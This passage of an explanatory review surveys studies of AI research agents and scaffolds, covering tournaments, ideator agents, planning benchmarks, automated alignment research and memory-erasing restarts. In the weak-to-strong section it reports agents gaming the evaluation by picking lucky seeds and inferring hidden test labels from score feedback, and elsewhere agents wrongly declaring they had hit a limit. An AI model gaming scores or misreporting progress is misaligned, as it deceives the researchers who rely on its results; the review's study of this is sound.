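A newcomer at 1200 therefore has a 24% chance of beating a hypothesis at 1400. After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win would raise the newcomer to 1224 and lower its opponent to 1376.

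Over roughly 200 research goals, the best rating and the average of the top ten both kept rising as the runs used more computation. Since the model stayed the same, the scaffold seems to draw out better ideas than the model gives at first.

But Elo ratings only measure how ideas compare with others in the same pool. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the average stays near 1200 whether the ideas are good or bad. The top rating would also tend to rise in a longer run even if the ideas never improved, because the best of 100 ideas usually looks better than the best of ten. The same model also writes, revises and judges the hypotheses. A revision that adds a plausible mechanism and a tidy list of experiments may win more debates without being more likely to be true.

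Google's researchers checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This suggests that the tournament can detect factual and logical errors. It is weaker evidence that the tournament can identify which of two untested hypotheses is more worth a year of laboratory work.

### Laboratory tests of its hypotheses

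Experiments can test a model's ideas without relying on the model's own evaluation. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), the *Nature* paper on the system, describes one such test on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed hypotheses about which epigenetic changes (changes in how cells switch genes on and off) might drive the disease. Experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses, and the system then identified drugs for those three targets. Two of the drugs significantly reduced fibrosis in miniature livers grown from human cells, without poisoning the cells.

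*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports tests of 25 drugs, five of which showed significant activity. The researchers already knew that three of the five worked against fibrosis, and the system had suggested the other two. One of its suggestions, the approved cancer drug vorinostat, produced a 91% reduction in one set of disease-related changes in how cells package their DNA. Two successes from three targets is a good result, but three is very few, and the drugs still have to work in patients.

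In a second test, described in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Penadés's group had already worked out the answer but had not published it. The group had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The system arrived at the group's explanation, which is that the DNA picks up tails from a range of viruses and uses them to enter new hosts.

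However, the system had a considerable head start. According to a *New Scientist* report quoted by the forum commenter noggin scratcher, the researchers gave the system their 2023 paper on how this DNA steals virus tails. At the time, they thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also use tails floating outside. The system may simply have lacked the assumption that had held the researchers back. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

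Combining those pieces is still useful scientific work. But people chose the problem in both tests, and in the liver test they also chose among the hypotheses. The tests are therefore better evidence of the system's ability to find an approach than of its ability to choose a problem. To learn what the tournament contributed, researchers would have to give Gemini the same question and papers in a single prompt, then test its first suggestion in the laboratory too.

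Google's *Gemini for Science* offers hypothesis generation and computational experiments as separate tools. Google also opened the co-scientist to more researchers in May 2026. Nature Asia (2026) reports that *Nature* published the co-scientist paper on the same day as one on Robin, a multi-agent system from the research organisation FutureHouse, and that both teams expect a scientist always to be in the loop.

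### Good ideas and a weak coder

When an agent has to carry out the ideas itself, better ideas may not be enough. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, tested this directly by giving an agent ideas from outside. They took seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, on problems such as predicting rainfall from satellite data or making a network forget part of its training data (machine unlearning). They scored each solution by how much of the distance between the baseline and the best human entry it covered:

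score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

A solution that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. GPT-4o ran in MLAB, the general-purpose scaffold that also appears in InnoGym. The model had eight attempts at each competition, and only the best one counted.

In one condition, GPT-4o had to find its own ideas. In another, the researchers gave it ideas from leading papers and top competitors' reports. In a third, a separate ideation agent supplied the ideas. This agent ran on o1, a stronger reasoning model, and organised the literature into chains of papers that build on one another.

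| Source of ideas | Rainfall | Unlearning | Mean of the other five | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself | 47.5 | −18.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| People | 12.3 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Ideation agent on o1 | 39.4 | 11.8 | −0.3 | 7.1 |

The overall means can't establish which source of ideas was best, because they depend on two competitions with opposite results. Without the rainfall competition, GPT-4o's own ideas would come last instead of second. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. The human ideas came from people who had already implemented them successfully, and a competent implementation of a winning idea should score close to 100. GPT-4o scored 3.5 when given those ideas.

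Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that agents struggle both to produce good ideas and to implement them. Their conclusion is about agents from early 2025, and GPT-4o is a poor programmer by current standards. But it agrees with the InnoGym results, in which poor implementation was the larger obstacle. Low scores from that period are therefore weak evidence about whether a scaffold improved an agent's planning.

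When a language model rated the novelty of the agents' solutions in the study, its ratings correlated poorly with how well the solutions performed. The co-scientist's tournament considers other qualities besides novelty, but the result is a reason for caution about any ranking that comes from a model alone.

### An ideator that the coder can call

A newer experiment had a stronger coder, and outside help made a clear difference. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, built a system called MLE-Ideator for Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. One agent, the implementer, writes and runs the code. When its progress stalls, it can ask a second agent, the ideator, for help. (Researchers can also use this kind of split to measure a model's judgement separately from its coding, as in the direct tests of research judgement discussed later.)

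In its request, the implementer states the problem, what it has tried and what it wants to achieve. The ideator also sees the code, logs and scores so far. It first says whether to keep refining the current approach or go back to an earlier solution and take a new path, then gives one action and a short reason for it. The prompt forbids it to list alternatives, so if the model compares options, it must do so in its hidden reasoning.

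In one competition, for example, the implementer was predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, and the numerical data were adding little to its predictions. The ideator suggested combining them into ratios, such as the share of a user's comments that were in the pizza forum. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.64. In a whale-identification competition, the ideator suggested new settings for the training objective, but the result got worse.

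The main comparison covers 51 competitions, with three runs each and a limit of 50 steps and one hour. A score of 0 matches the worst human entry and 100 the best. The implementer was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

| Ideator | Mean, Sonnet as coder | Best of three, Sonnet as coder | Mean, Qwen as coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.2 | 56.6 | 25.2 |
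| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 58.5 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 58.4 | 63.1 | 29.8 |

The row where Sonnet advises Sonnet is the most relevant to hidden ability, because the same model fills both roles and no ideas come from people or papers. The mean still rises by 7.9 points. AIDE's tree search with the same model scored 50.7, no better than the plain agent.

The gain might have come from interrupting the agent rather than from the ideas, so Zhang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ideator with a fixed message on the 22 easiest competitions. The agent scored 69.7 alone, 68.7 with a message that the ideator had no suggestions, 75.0 with "Keep improving the performance of your solution", and 80.1 with Sonnet's ideas. They call the effect of the encouraging message small, but it accounts for 5.3 of the 10.4 points gained with Sonnet's ideas. If only the best of three runs counts,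 it accounts for 4.3 of 11.8 points.

So between a third and a half of the benefit came from a sentence that contains no ideas. The agent working alone used only 15 of its 50 steps on average, which suggests that it often stopped as soon as it had something that worked. A scaffold that lets a model stop this early does hide some of its ability, but the agent lacked persistence, which takes no skill in choosing research directions.

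The other five points are better evidence about ideas. When Sonnet only had to choose the next step, it evidently found improvements that it had not pursued while coding. Extra computation explains some of this gain, since a run with the ideator cost $1.40 instead of $0.90. The ideas were also mostly routine for a Kaggle competitor. Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, and a newer model that doesn't stop early would gain less from being told to continue. It may or may not gain as much from the ideas.

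The results with Qwen as the coder partly support the view that weak implementation limits the value of good ideas. Sonnet's advice raised Sonnet's score by 7.9 points but Qwen's by only 2.6. The trained ideator's advice raised Sonnet's score by 7.8 points and Qwen's by 4.4, although these gains were about the same in proportion to the coders' starting scores.

### What training adds

The trained ideator in the last row learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 requests for help from ten other competitions. Qwen wrote eight ideas for each request, and a coding agent had one step to carry out each idea. The idea received a reward of 1 if the score improved, 0 if it didn't and −1 if the answer was in the wrong format.

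The method, called GRPO, then compares each reward with the others for the same request:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose two of the eight ideas improve the score and six don't. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful ideas each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write ideas like the successful two and less likely to write ones like the others.

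After training, Qwen's advice raised Sonnet's mean score by 5.2 points more than before, making this small model as good an ideator as Sonnet. Its 2.2-point lead on the best of three runs may be luck.

A gain from prompting and a gain from training are different kinds of evidence. The prompt "Keep improving" contains no information about machine learning, so the model could already do whatever it does better afterwards. Training changed Qwen itself by giving it the results of up to 8,000 experiments on which ideas work. As far as this experiment shows, a better scaffold alone could not have gotten the same advice from the original Qwen.

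The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. METR's guidelines allow that a small change to training can expose an ability that a model already has, and this was a light form of training. It also could only reward ideas that Qwen itself had proposed, so Qwen could already produce the good ones. But it did not reliably propose them first. Doing so is a large part of choosing a direction, and Qwen acquired that tendency from the experiments.

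Training also changed the kinds of ideas that Qwen proposed. The share of ideas about creating new input features rose from 13.4% to 20.9%, and these ideas improved the score 64.6% of the time, more often than any other kind. Qwen could have been prompted to pay more attention to features, so this shift might count as elicitation. But given the success rate of each kind of idea, the new mixture alone would raise the share of ideas that help by only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so most of the improvement must come from better ideas within each kind.

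To measure how much of this ability Qwen had before training, one could have the untrained model write eight ideas, run all of them and keep the best. If that idea worked as well as the trained model's single suggestion, the training would mainly have replaced a search through ideas the model could already produce.

### Planning without any code

An agent's score depends partly on its coding. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) removed the coding and graded research plans directly. They took 200 papers selected for prominent presentation at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and used a model to reduce each abstract to a short research idea. The model under test then turned each idea into a plan with an introduction, key literature, methods, experiments, and a section on resources and ethics.

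Another model graded the plan with yes-or-no questions drawn from the original paper. For example, one idea was to find out whether attacks that get past a chatbot's refusals still produce useful answers. GPT-5's plan got a yes for proposing a suitable measure of usefulness, but a no for not proposing to analyse whether the loss of quality grows with task difficulty. The grader agreed with human experts on about 90% of such questions.

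GPT-5 scored 62.0% when given a one-line request and a list of section titles. Detailed instructions raised the score to 63.0%, and adding an example plan raised it to 63.2%. The longer prompt mostly helped GPT-5 fill in the last section, on resources and ethics, and did little for research design. With the example, the score for resources and ethics rose from 73.8% to 81.0%, while the score for methods fell from 70.9% to 70.2%.

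Huang and colleagues also tested the models in a ReAct scaffold that let them search for papers up to five times and read up to five. GPT-5 scored 61.9%, no better than with the one-line request, but GPT-4.1's score rose from 34.9% to 47.4%. When the researchers gave the models three relevant papers directly, GPT-4.1 gained 3.5 points and GPT-5 gained 0.2. These results are consistent with the scaffold providing knowledge that GPT-4.1 lacks and GPT-5 already has.

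The search tool was also poor. In one case, the agent searched for a 2015 paper by its title and authors and got only papers from 2016 or later. GPT-5 had cited that paper correctly without any tools, but in the scaffold it cited less relevant papers from the search results. A scaffold can therefore hide a model's knowledge by giving it worse information than it already has.

Training on finished plans did not help either. When Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans from older papers, its score fell from 40.8% to 31.6%. Most of the drop came from the resources section, because published papers often leave out details about resources. The model also invented more references. Qwen had instead learned from whether its own ideas worked.

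The later revision of the study changes the conclusion about tools. Huang and colleagues built a new test from 100 ICML 2026 papers and gave it to GPT-5.5, which scored 62.0% alone and 75.1% in Codex with a much better tool for searching and reading papers. Codex used this tool about 21 times per plan. The literature score rose most, from 17.5% to 40.5%, while methods rose from 81.5% to 91.8% and experiments from 67.3% to 80.5%. So a good scaffold can considerably improve a strong model's plans, and the flat result for GPT-5 was probably partly due to the weak tools.

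Part of this gain may be ability that GPT-5.5 already had. The search tool excluded everything published after 1 December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ends, so the model may have seen many of the papers in training and failed to recall them without a search. But the search also gives the model outside content, and the grading favours plans that cover more points, so longer plans would score higher too. The comparison also changed both the harness and the search tool, so running GPT-5.5 in Codex without the paper search would show how much of the 13 points comes from the harness.

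All of these plans start from an idea that experts had already judged to be among the best of the year. Someone else has chosen the problem and usually the general approach, so a high score shows that a model can work out how to pursue a good direction, but not that it could pick that idea out of a list of ten.

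## Assigned directions and clean restarts against convergence on a few ideas

A model can still settle on a few ideas when planning is separated from coding. Copies of one model tend to choose the same research directions, and a single copy that works for days tends to stay with an approach it chose early. Developers have tried to counter this by giving each agent a different starting direction or by erasing an agent's memory partway through a run. Erasing memory is the more informative test of hidden ability because, unlike assigning a direction, it can't give the agent any ideas.

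### Nine agents on one alignment problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

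In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher was a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The agents could use the teacher's labels, which contained many errors, but not the correct ones. Their score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

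The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

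The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is weak evidence of who had better judgement, because the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test set more like a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified entries when they caught agents gaming the task.

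However, overfitting does not fully explain the best method's performance. On two new datasets, the method had a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, and the code result was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

### Teams with and without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, each agent's prompt recommended a different starting point, while the undirected team got no recommendations. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic reports that the undirected team scored almost triple the human baseline, which is a little under 0.69. The undirected team therefore achieved more than half of the directed team's improvement over the human baseline.

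To track variety, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions). They then calculated the Shannon entropy, the measure of variety used in the Kaggle studies, across the agents active at each moment. The undirected agents soon converged on a few families, including self-training. The directed agents stayed spread out, even though their assignments guaranteed variety only at the start and they could read each other's findings and move to whatever was working.

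The experiment had only one team of each kind, though. Because the agents shared findings and code, one lucky discovery could improve a whole team's results, so a team of nine agents doesn't count as nine independent tests. A repeat might well find a smaller or larger difference.

### Who supplied the directions

Whether the directed team reveals a hidden ability depends on what its prompts contained. The researchers chose to give each agent a different starting point, which Anthropic describes as "intentionally ambiguous". One prompt recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another suggested thinking about how to reweight the data. Neither published account specifies whether a person or Claude wrote the prompts.

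These prompts name a family of methods and leave the agent to work out the rest. A suggestion to reweight the data, for example, specifies none of the steps in one of the resulting methods. For each training example, the agent checked whether the teacher's label matched the labels of similar examples, using the student's internal representations to measure similarity. It combined this check with three other signals, kept the better half of the data and trained the student on that half, reaching a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues also report that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

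Even so, the prompts mention approaches to this particular problem, which makes them mild versions of the task-specific hints that METR excludes. Opus surely knew about reweighting data already, as any machine-learning researcher would. The undirected agents lacked a way to divide the possibilities among themselves. The researchers supplied that division and a little content, and left the agents to come up with the methods.

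Having one Claude agent write nine different starting points and hand them out would be a cleaner test. Wen and colleagues tried a related approach during development, having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments began, much as the first AI Scientist did. Progress was much worse. The ideas were heavily concentrated in a few directions, such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents committed to them wasted computing time after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction.

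This suggests that Claude might not have produced an even spread of directions if asked. But producing nine broad, distinct ideas is easier than producing a large pool of detailed ones.

### Fixed workflows and the test in production

The development runs also provide evidence against prescribing the stages of research as a simple remedy for poor planning. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed sequence in which agents proposed ideas, made plans, wrote code, ran a quick check, trained the model in full and analysed the result. Agents did worse with this workflow than with no prescribed workflow.

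They argue that a fixed sequence pushes an agent into full training before it knows whether the assumption behind its idea is sound. Agents without a workflow first designed a small experiment to test the assumption, and trained in full only if it held. If that is right, the workflow hid planning ability by dictating when and how to plan. Pro² Agent's success in Kaggle competitions fits this explanation, because its prescribed procedure began with the same kind of small experiment. Wen and colleagues caution that they didn't validate these observations at full scale.

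A trial on a larger model was less successful. The researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example and corrects the labels accordingly. It requires the untrained student to have reasonably clear preferences between answers, and in production those preferences were too weak. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, by asking only for a single-letter choice.

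Wen and colleagues also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. An agent with good judgement about directions might have favoured methods likely to work elsewhere, but the score didn't reward that. They question whether research taste matters at all on such problems, because an agent that can easily test many varied ideas doesn't need to guess which one is best.

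### Many agents choosing the same project

Testing many ideas works only if the agents don't all test the same ones. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each chose their own AI safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if they had been spread evenly across about 60 projects. When the same agents followed a procedure that included a random draw, that number rose to about 890.

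The second figure can exceed the number of agents, presumably because it reflects how rarely two agents choose the same project. The 120 agents form 7,140 pairs. If every agent picked at random from 60 equally popular projects, about 119 pairs would share a project, compared with about eight pairs for 890 projects.

The agent first divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each. It weights each option by how much promising work the option contains, judging by the examples and ignoring how crowded the area seems. It then runs a line of code to draw one option at random in proportion to the weights, because language models can't reliably choose at random on their own. The agent divides the chosen option into narrower ones and repeats the procedure until it reaches a single question it could test with a first experiment.

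Suppose 120 identical agents all give three options weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If each takes its favourite, all 120 choose the first option. If each instead picks at random using those weights, about 48 choose the first, 42 the second and 30 the third, even though their opinions are the same as before.

The instructions contain no research ideas, and the model provides both the options and the weights, so the experiment shows that models can name far more projects than they choose. A planning step alone may not lead agents to pursue those projects, because agents that listed options and then took their favourite did not clearly choose a wider range of projects than agents with no help. The experiment can't show whether the additional projects were any good, and Averroes Labs could not measure how much quality an agent gives up when the draw assigns it something other than its first choice.

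Crowding also differs from poor judgement. The best project for an agent working alone may be a poor choice for the hundredth agent with the same preferences, and no agent can know from its own context what the others have picked. A scaffold that coordinates their choices would help even a group of excellent researchers.

Averroes Labs also studied whether agents would adopt the procedure if they found it in a web search. Small changes in presentation had a large effect. With one title, 4 of 20 agents running GPT-6 Astra followed it, and 15 of 16 did when the title was closer to the question they had searched for. Agents followed the procedure less often when it was worded as an order than as advice, partly because OpenAI's agents often replied that a web page had no authority over their task. Agents given optional research advice on Curation-Bench had mostly ignored it, but that advice was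 hard to implement, whereas the procedure requires a short list and one line of code.

### Few new ideas from 936 agents

Other studies find the same narrowing in larger samples. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas with five agent frameworks and five models, and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas. The model seems to affect how much the ideas narrow. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports that reasoning models explore a wider range of ideas than models without extended reasoning, which converge on similar ones.

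The largest trial of agents working as a research community ran for twelve weeks in 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 human laboratories operated 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged thousands of messages. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), the research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts.

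The clearest evidence on new ideas comes from continual learning, the agents' largest topic, which is about training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method was proposed in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

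The comparison favours the humans because all of their papers had been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, while the agent studies had not been filtered this way. In a separate comparison with 202 ordinary human preprints, the agents' work scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a 10-point scale. But those scores came from two Gemini models that read only the text, and Maier reports that all 21 text-only judges tested in the study failed a basic check with scrambled words. The true difference is probably large, though smaller than the gap between 90% and 20%.

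It is hard to tell how much the scaffold contributed to this result. The agents ran in many laboratories with different arrangements, so no single missing planning step explains it, but the researchers did not compare scaffolds while holding the model fixed. In one controlled trial, they showed agents each other's scores, and the agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Sharing results is a feature of the scaffold, so in that trial the scaffold reduced variety.

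### Convergence within a single run

A single agent can narrow its search even with no other agents to copy. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a programming contest puzzle with a continuous score. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the weaker runs stayed far behind even after spending much more money. The model was capable of finding the better approach, since it did so in some runs, but in others it kept refining a worse one.

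Cai and colleagues mapped the agents' programs by how similar their approaches were. A language model rewrote each program as a plain specification, to remove differences in variable names and layout, and then judged which of several programs took more similar approaches. An algorithm placed similar programs close together. On five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of the judgements that the algorithm had not used. Most runs stayed in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. On one scheduling task, though, the regions overlapped heavily and agents moved freely between them.

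The agents' software periodically replaced a long conversation with a summary, but this did not free them. Fork-and-flush removes the conversation entirely and keeps the files. It works as follows:

1. Four agents start from empty workspaces, and each spends about 6% of the total budget. The scaffold keeps the one with the highest score as the leader.
2. The leader works alone until the run has spent 33% of the budget.
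3. The scaffold copies the leader's files to four new agents, each of which starts with an empty conversation and spends about 6% of the budget.
4. The agent with the highest score becomes the new leader, and the scaffold discards the other three.
5. The new leader works alone until the run has spent 66% of the budget. Steps 3 and 4 then happen once more, and the last leader uses whatever remains.

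The discarded agents use about 54% of the budget, so the work that leads to the final answer gets less than half of what an uninterrupted agent gets.

The schedule is fixed because an earlier version, which waited for progress to stall before acting, ran out of budget first in 15 of 25 runs. This happened partly because tiny improvements kept restarting the wait. AdaptiveSearch, the agent that broadens its search on FML-bench, avoids some of this problem by ignoring gains below a threshold, but a single threshold may not suit every task.

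### Results on thirteen tasks

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks, including packing shapes into a rectangle, locating a source of groundwater contamination and building a very small image classifier. They compared it with one uninterrupted agent and with best-of-four, in which four separate agents each get a quarter of the budget and only the best result counts. All three approaches used the same model and budget within each task. Some runs lasted several days.

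Each task's scores were rescaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, a relative gain of 66.0% over the single agent's 0.47 and 44.4% over best-of-four's 0.54. It had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks.

The percentages depend on the scale, which magnifies small differences. The average rose only from 26.90 to 27.04 on a task about reordering database tables, but from 23.7 to 57.5 on a puzzle about adding rectangles to a grid, and both tasks count equally in the overall figure. The scores are easier to interpret directly: an average fork-and-flush run (0.78) did slightly better than the best of several uninterrupted runs (0.75), each with the full budget.

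The exception was a code-breaking task, on which the single agent solved an average of 155 of 200 instances, fork-and-flush solved 145, and best-of-four solved 141. Agents may do better on this task by building steadily on one approach, which every form of branching interrupts.

To separate the branching from the loss of memory, Cai and colleagues tested each alone on 11 of the tasks:

| | Conversation kept | Conversation erased |
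|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four branches, best one kept | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Erasing the conversation raised the average with or without branches. For an agent working alone, it improved the result on six tasks and worsened it on five. With four branches to choose from, it helped on nine of the 11. A fresh start therefore seems to make the next attempt more variable, and selecting by score turns that variability into progress by keeping the attempts that went well.

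For example, at one restart in a run on the shape-packing task, three of the four new agents kept the approach already in the files. The fourth changed the program so much in its first submission that it moved 43 times as far on the map as a typical step. That agent became the leader, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for uninterrupted runs.

In each of the later rounds, two of the four new agents were also told to choose a different approach and accept worse results at first. These agents won 46% of the rounds, about what chance would produce. The instruction may have changed what they tried, but it didn't make them more successful than agents that had only lost their memory.

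### Keeping only the best program

Fork-and-flush leaves the new agent surrounded by its predecessor's files, which may include notes and abandoned attempts. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, delete those as well. Their method runs in four rounds:

1. Four agents work in parallel, each with its own conversation. An agent edits a program, the scaffold scores it, and the agent proposes another change.
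2. Before each proposal, an agent can read the programs and scores of the other three.
3. At the end of the round, the scaffold deletes all four conversations and every program except the one with the best score.
4. Four new agents start from that program with empty conversations and the original instructions.

They tested it on four tasks with one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and three runs per method. Three of the tasks also appear in the fork-and-flush study, and the fourth is training a small language model in five minutes. At the same total cost, the team with forgetting had the best average on every task. Its lead over four separate agents averaged 10% and reached 15% at most, while its lead over a single agent averaged 22% and reached 39% at most. On the language-model task, the improvement was only about 2%.

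These leads combine the effects of forgetting and of sharing programs, because the four separate agents could not see each other's work. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the rectangle puzzle. They took runs that had stalled and continued each one twice, once with all its history and once with only its best program. Every agent then made 30 more proposals.

| Set-up | Gain with history kept | Gain after forgetting | Cost with history kept | Cost after forgetting |
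|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting did better in all three set-ups. It also cost a little over half as much, because the model no longer had to reread a long conversation at each step. The experiment covers one task, with three repeats from a single starting point in each set-up, and each difference is only about two standard errors. All three differences are in the same direction, which makes the overall result more convincing than any one row.

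The team that shared programs gained the most, which seems to conflict with the crowding in the 936-agent study. But before any forgetting, that team led the separate agents by 13% on one puzzle and was slightly behind them on another. When every agent works towards the same reliable score, crowding around a leader for a while may be worthwhile, provided that something later spreads the agents out again.

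### Giving up and running out of ideas

Tan and colleagues found that on the rectangle puzzle, the agent team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart, and the amount of reasoning per proposal fell by three-quarters. In the experiment with stalled runs, agents that forgot their history changed a median of 40 lines in their next proposal, compared with 6 for agents that kept it, and reasoned about three times as much.

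Often the agents had stopped trying. On a task to make a program run in fewer cycles on a simulated processor, single agents proposed nothing in 532 of 763 turns. These empty turns used up two-thirds of the money, and all but one ended with the agent declaring that it had reached a plateau. One agent called 1,710 cycles "the practical limit" but later reached 1,644, and the team with forgetting reached 1,077.

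Part of the benefit therefore comes from persistence, which also explained much of the gain when a fixed message told a Kaggle agent to keep improving its solution. A new conversation may also encourage effort because it begins with the full task description, whereas later turns contain only a short reminder. But persistence doesn't explain all of the benefit, because in the fork-and-flush experiments every agent received a message to keep working whenever the scaffold resumed it, and the uninterrupted agents still got stuck.

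One of the empty stretches comes closer to showing hidden planning ability. Over eleven turns, an agent worked out a promising new way for the program to look up values in a tree. It first rejected the idea because it overestimated the resources the idea would need. It later found the mistake and worked through the details, but still didn't try the idea because it looked complex and risky.

In one of the team runs, a fresh agent did try a bold change to the same part of the program. Its first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles compared with 1,201 for the program it started from, and its second only matched the starting program. The agent then borrowed a small trick from another agent's program and reached 1,136 cycles. A strict greedy rule would have discarded the idea after the first attempt.

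### Why restarts are strong evidence of hidden ability

A restart comes closer than most scaffold changes to showing that a scaffold was hiding an ability the model already had. It keeps the same model and budget and only deletes text, so any new approach that follows must come from the model or from programs the same model wrote. By contrast, the skills experiment by Zhong and colleagues brought in outside knowledge through a literature search, and a researcher named a promising family of methods for the directed team of Claude agents.

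The condition that the result reflect direction rather than coding skill is harder to meet, because a fresh agent may also write better code. But in the shape-packing run, the gain followed a visible change of approach, and in the stalled runs, the agents went back to making much larger changes.

By METR's criterion, the agents' failure to change course looks spurious, because one small change to the scaffold helped on nearly every task, and a lay observer could see from the flat scores when an agent was stuck. The model may still be partly at fault, because these agents had to lose their memory of failed attempts before they could change course, which a good researcher would not need to do. A better model might not need the reset either. But developers decide how much history to give the model, so a test that always includes all of it will understate what the model can do.

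The restarts bring out the model's ability to think of and develop another approach. They don't show that it can tell which approach is better, because both studies used an automatic score to make that choice. All of the tasks had such a score, and most were optimisation puzzles or engineering problems with little resemblance to choosing a research question. Deleting the record of failed attempts would also do more harm if each attempt had taken a month in a laboratory, since a fresh agent might repeat them.

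## Six-day research projects graded by the original authors

Most research questions have no automatic score to show that an approach has failed, so the agent has to notice this itself and decide what to try instead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two such questions and almost a week to work on each. Their project, CRUX, is led from Princeton University.

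### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues call their method shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a NeurIPS submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question. Since people chose the problem, the evaluation tests whether the agent can find an approach, judge its own results and change course.

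The first question, from researchers at AISI, was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that developers could control individually by changing the model's weights. The second, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a network that takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its predictions get worse without warning if the new rows differ too much from the labelled examples. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the network's internal signals, goes off when accuracy falls, and does not go off when the data change harmlessly.

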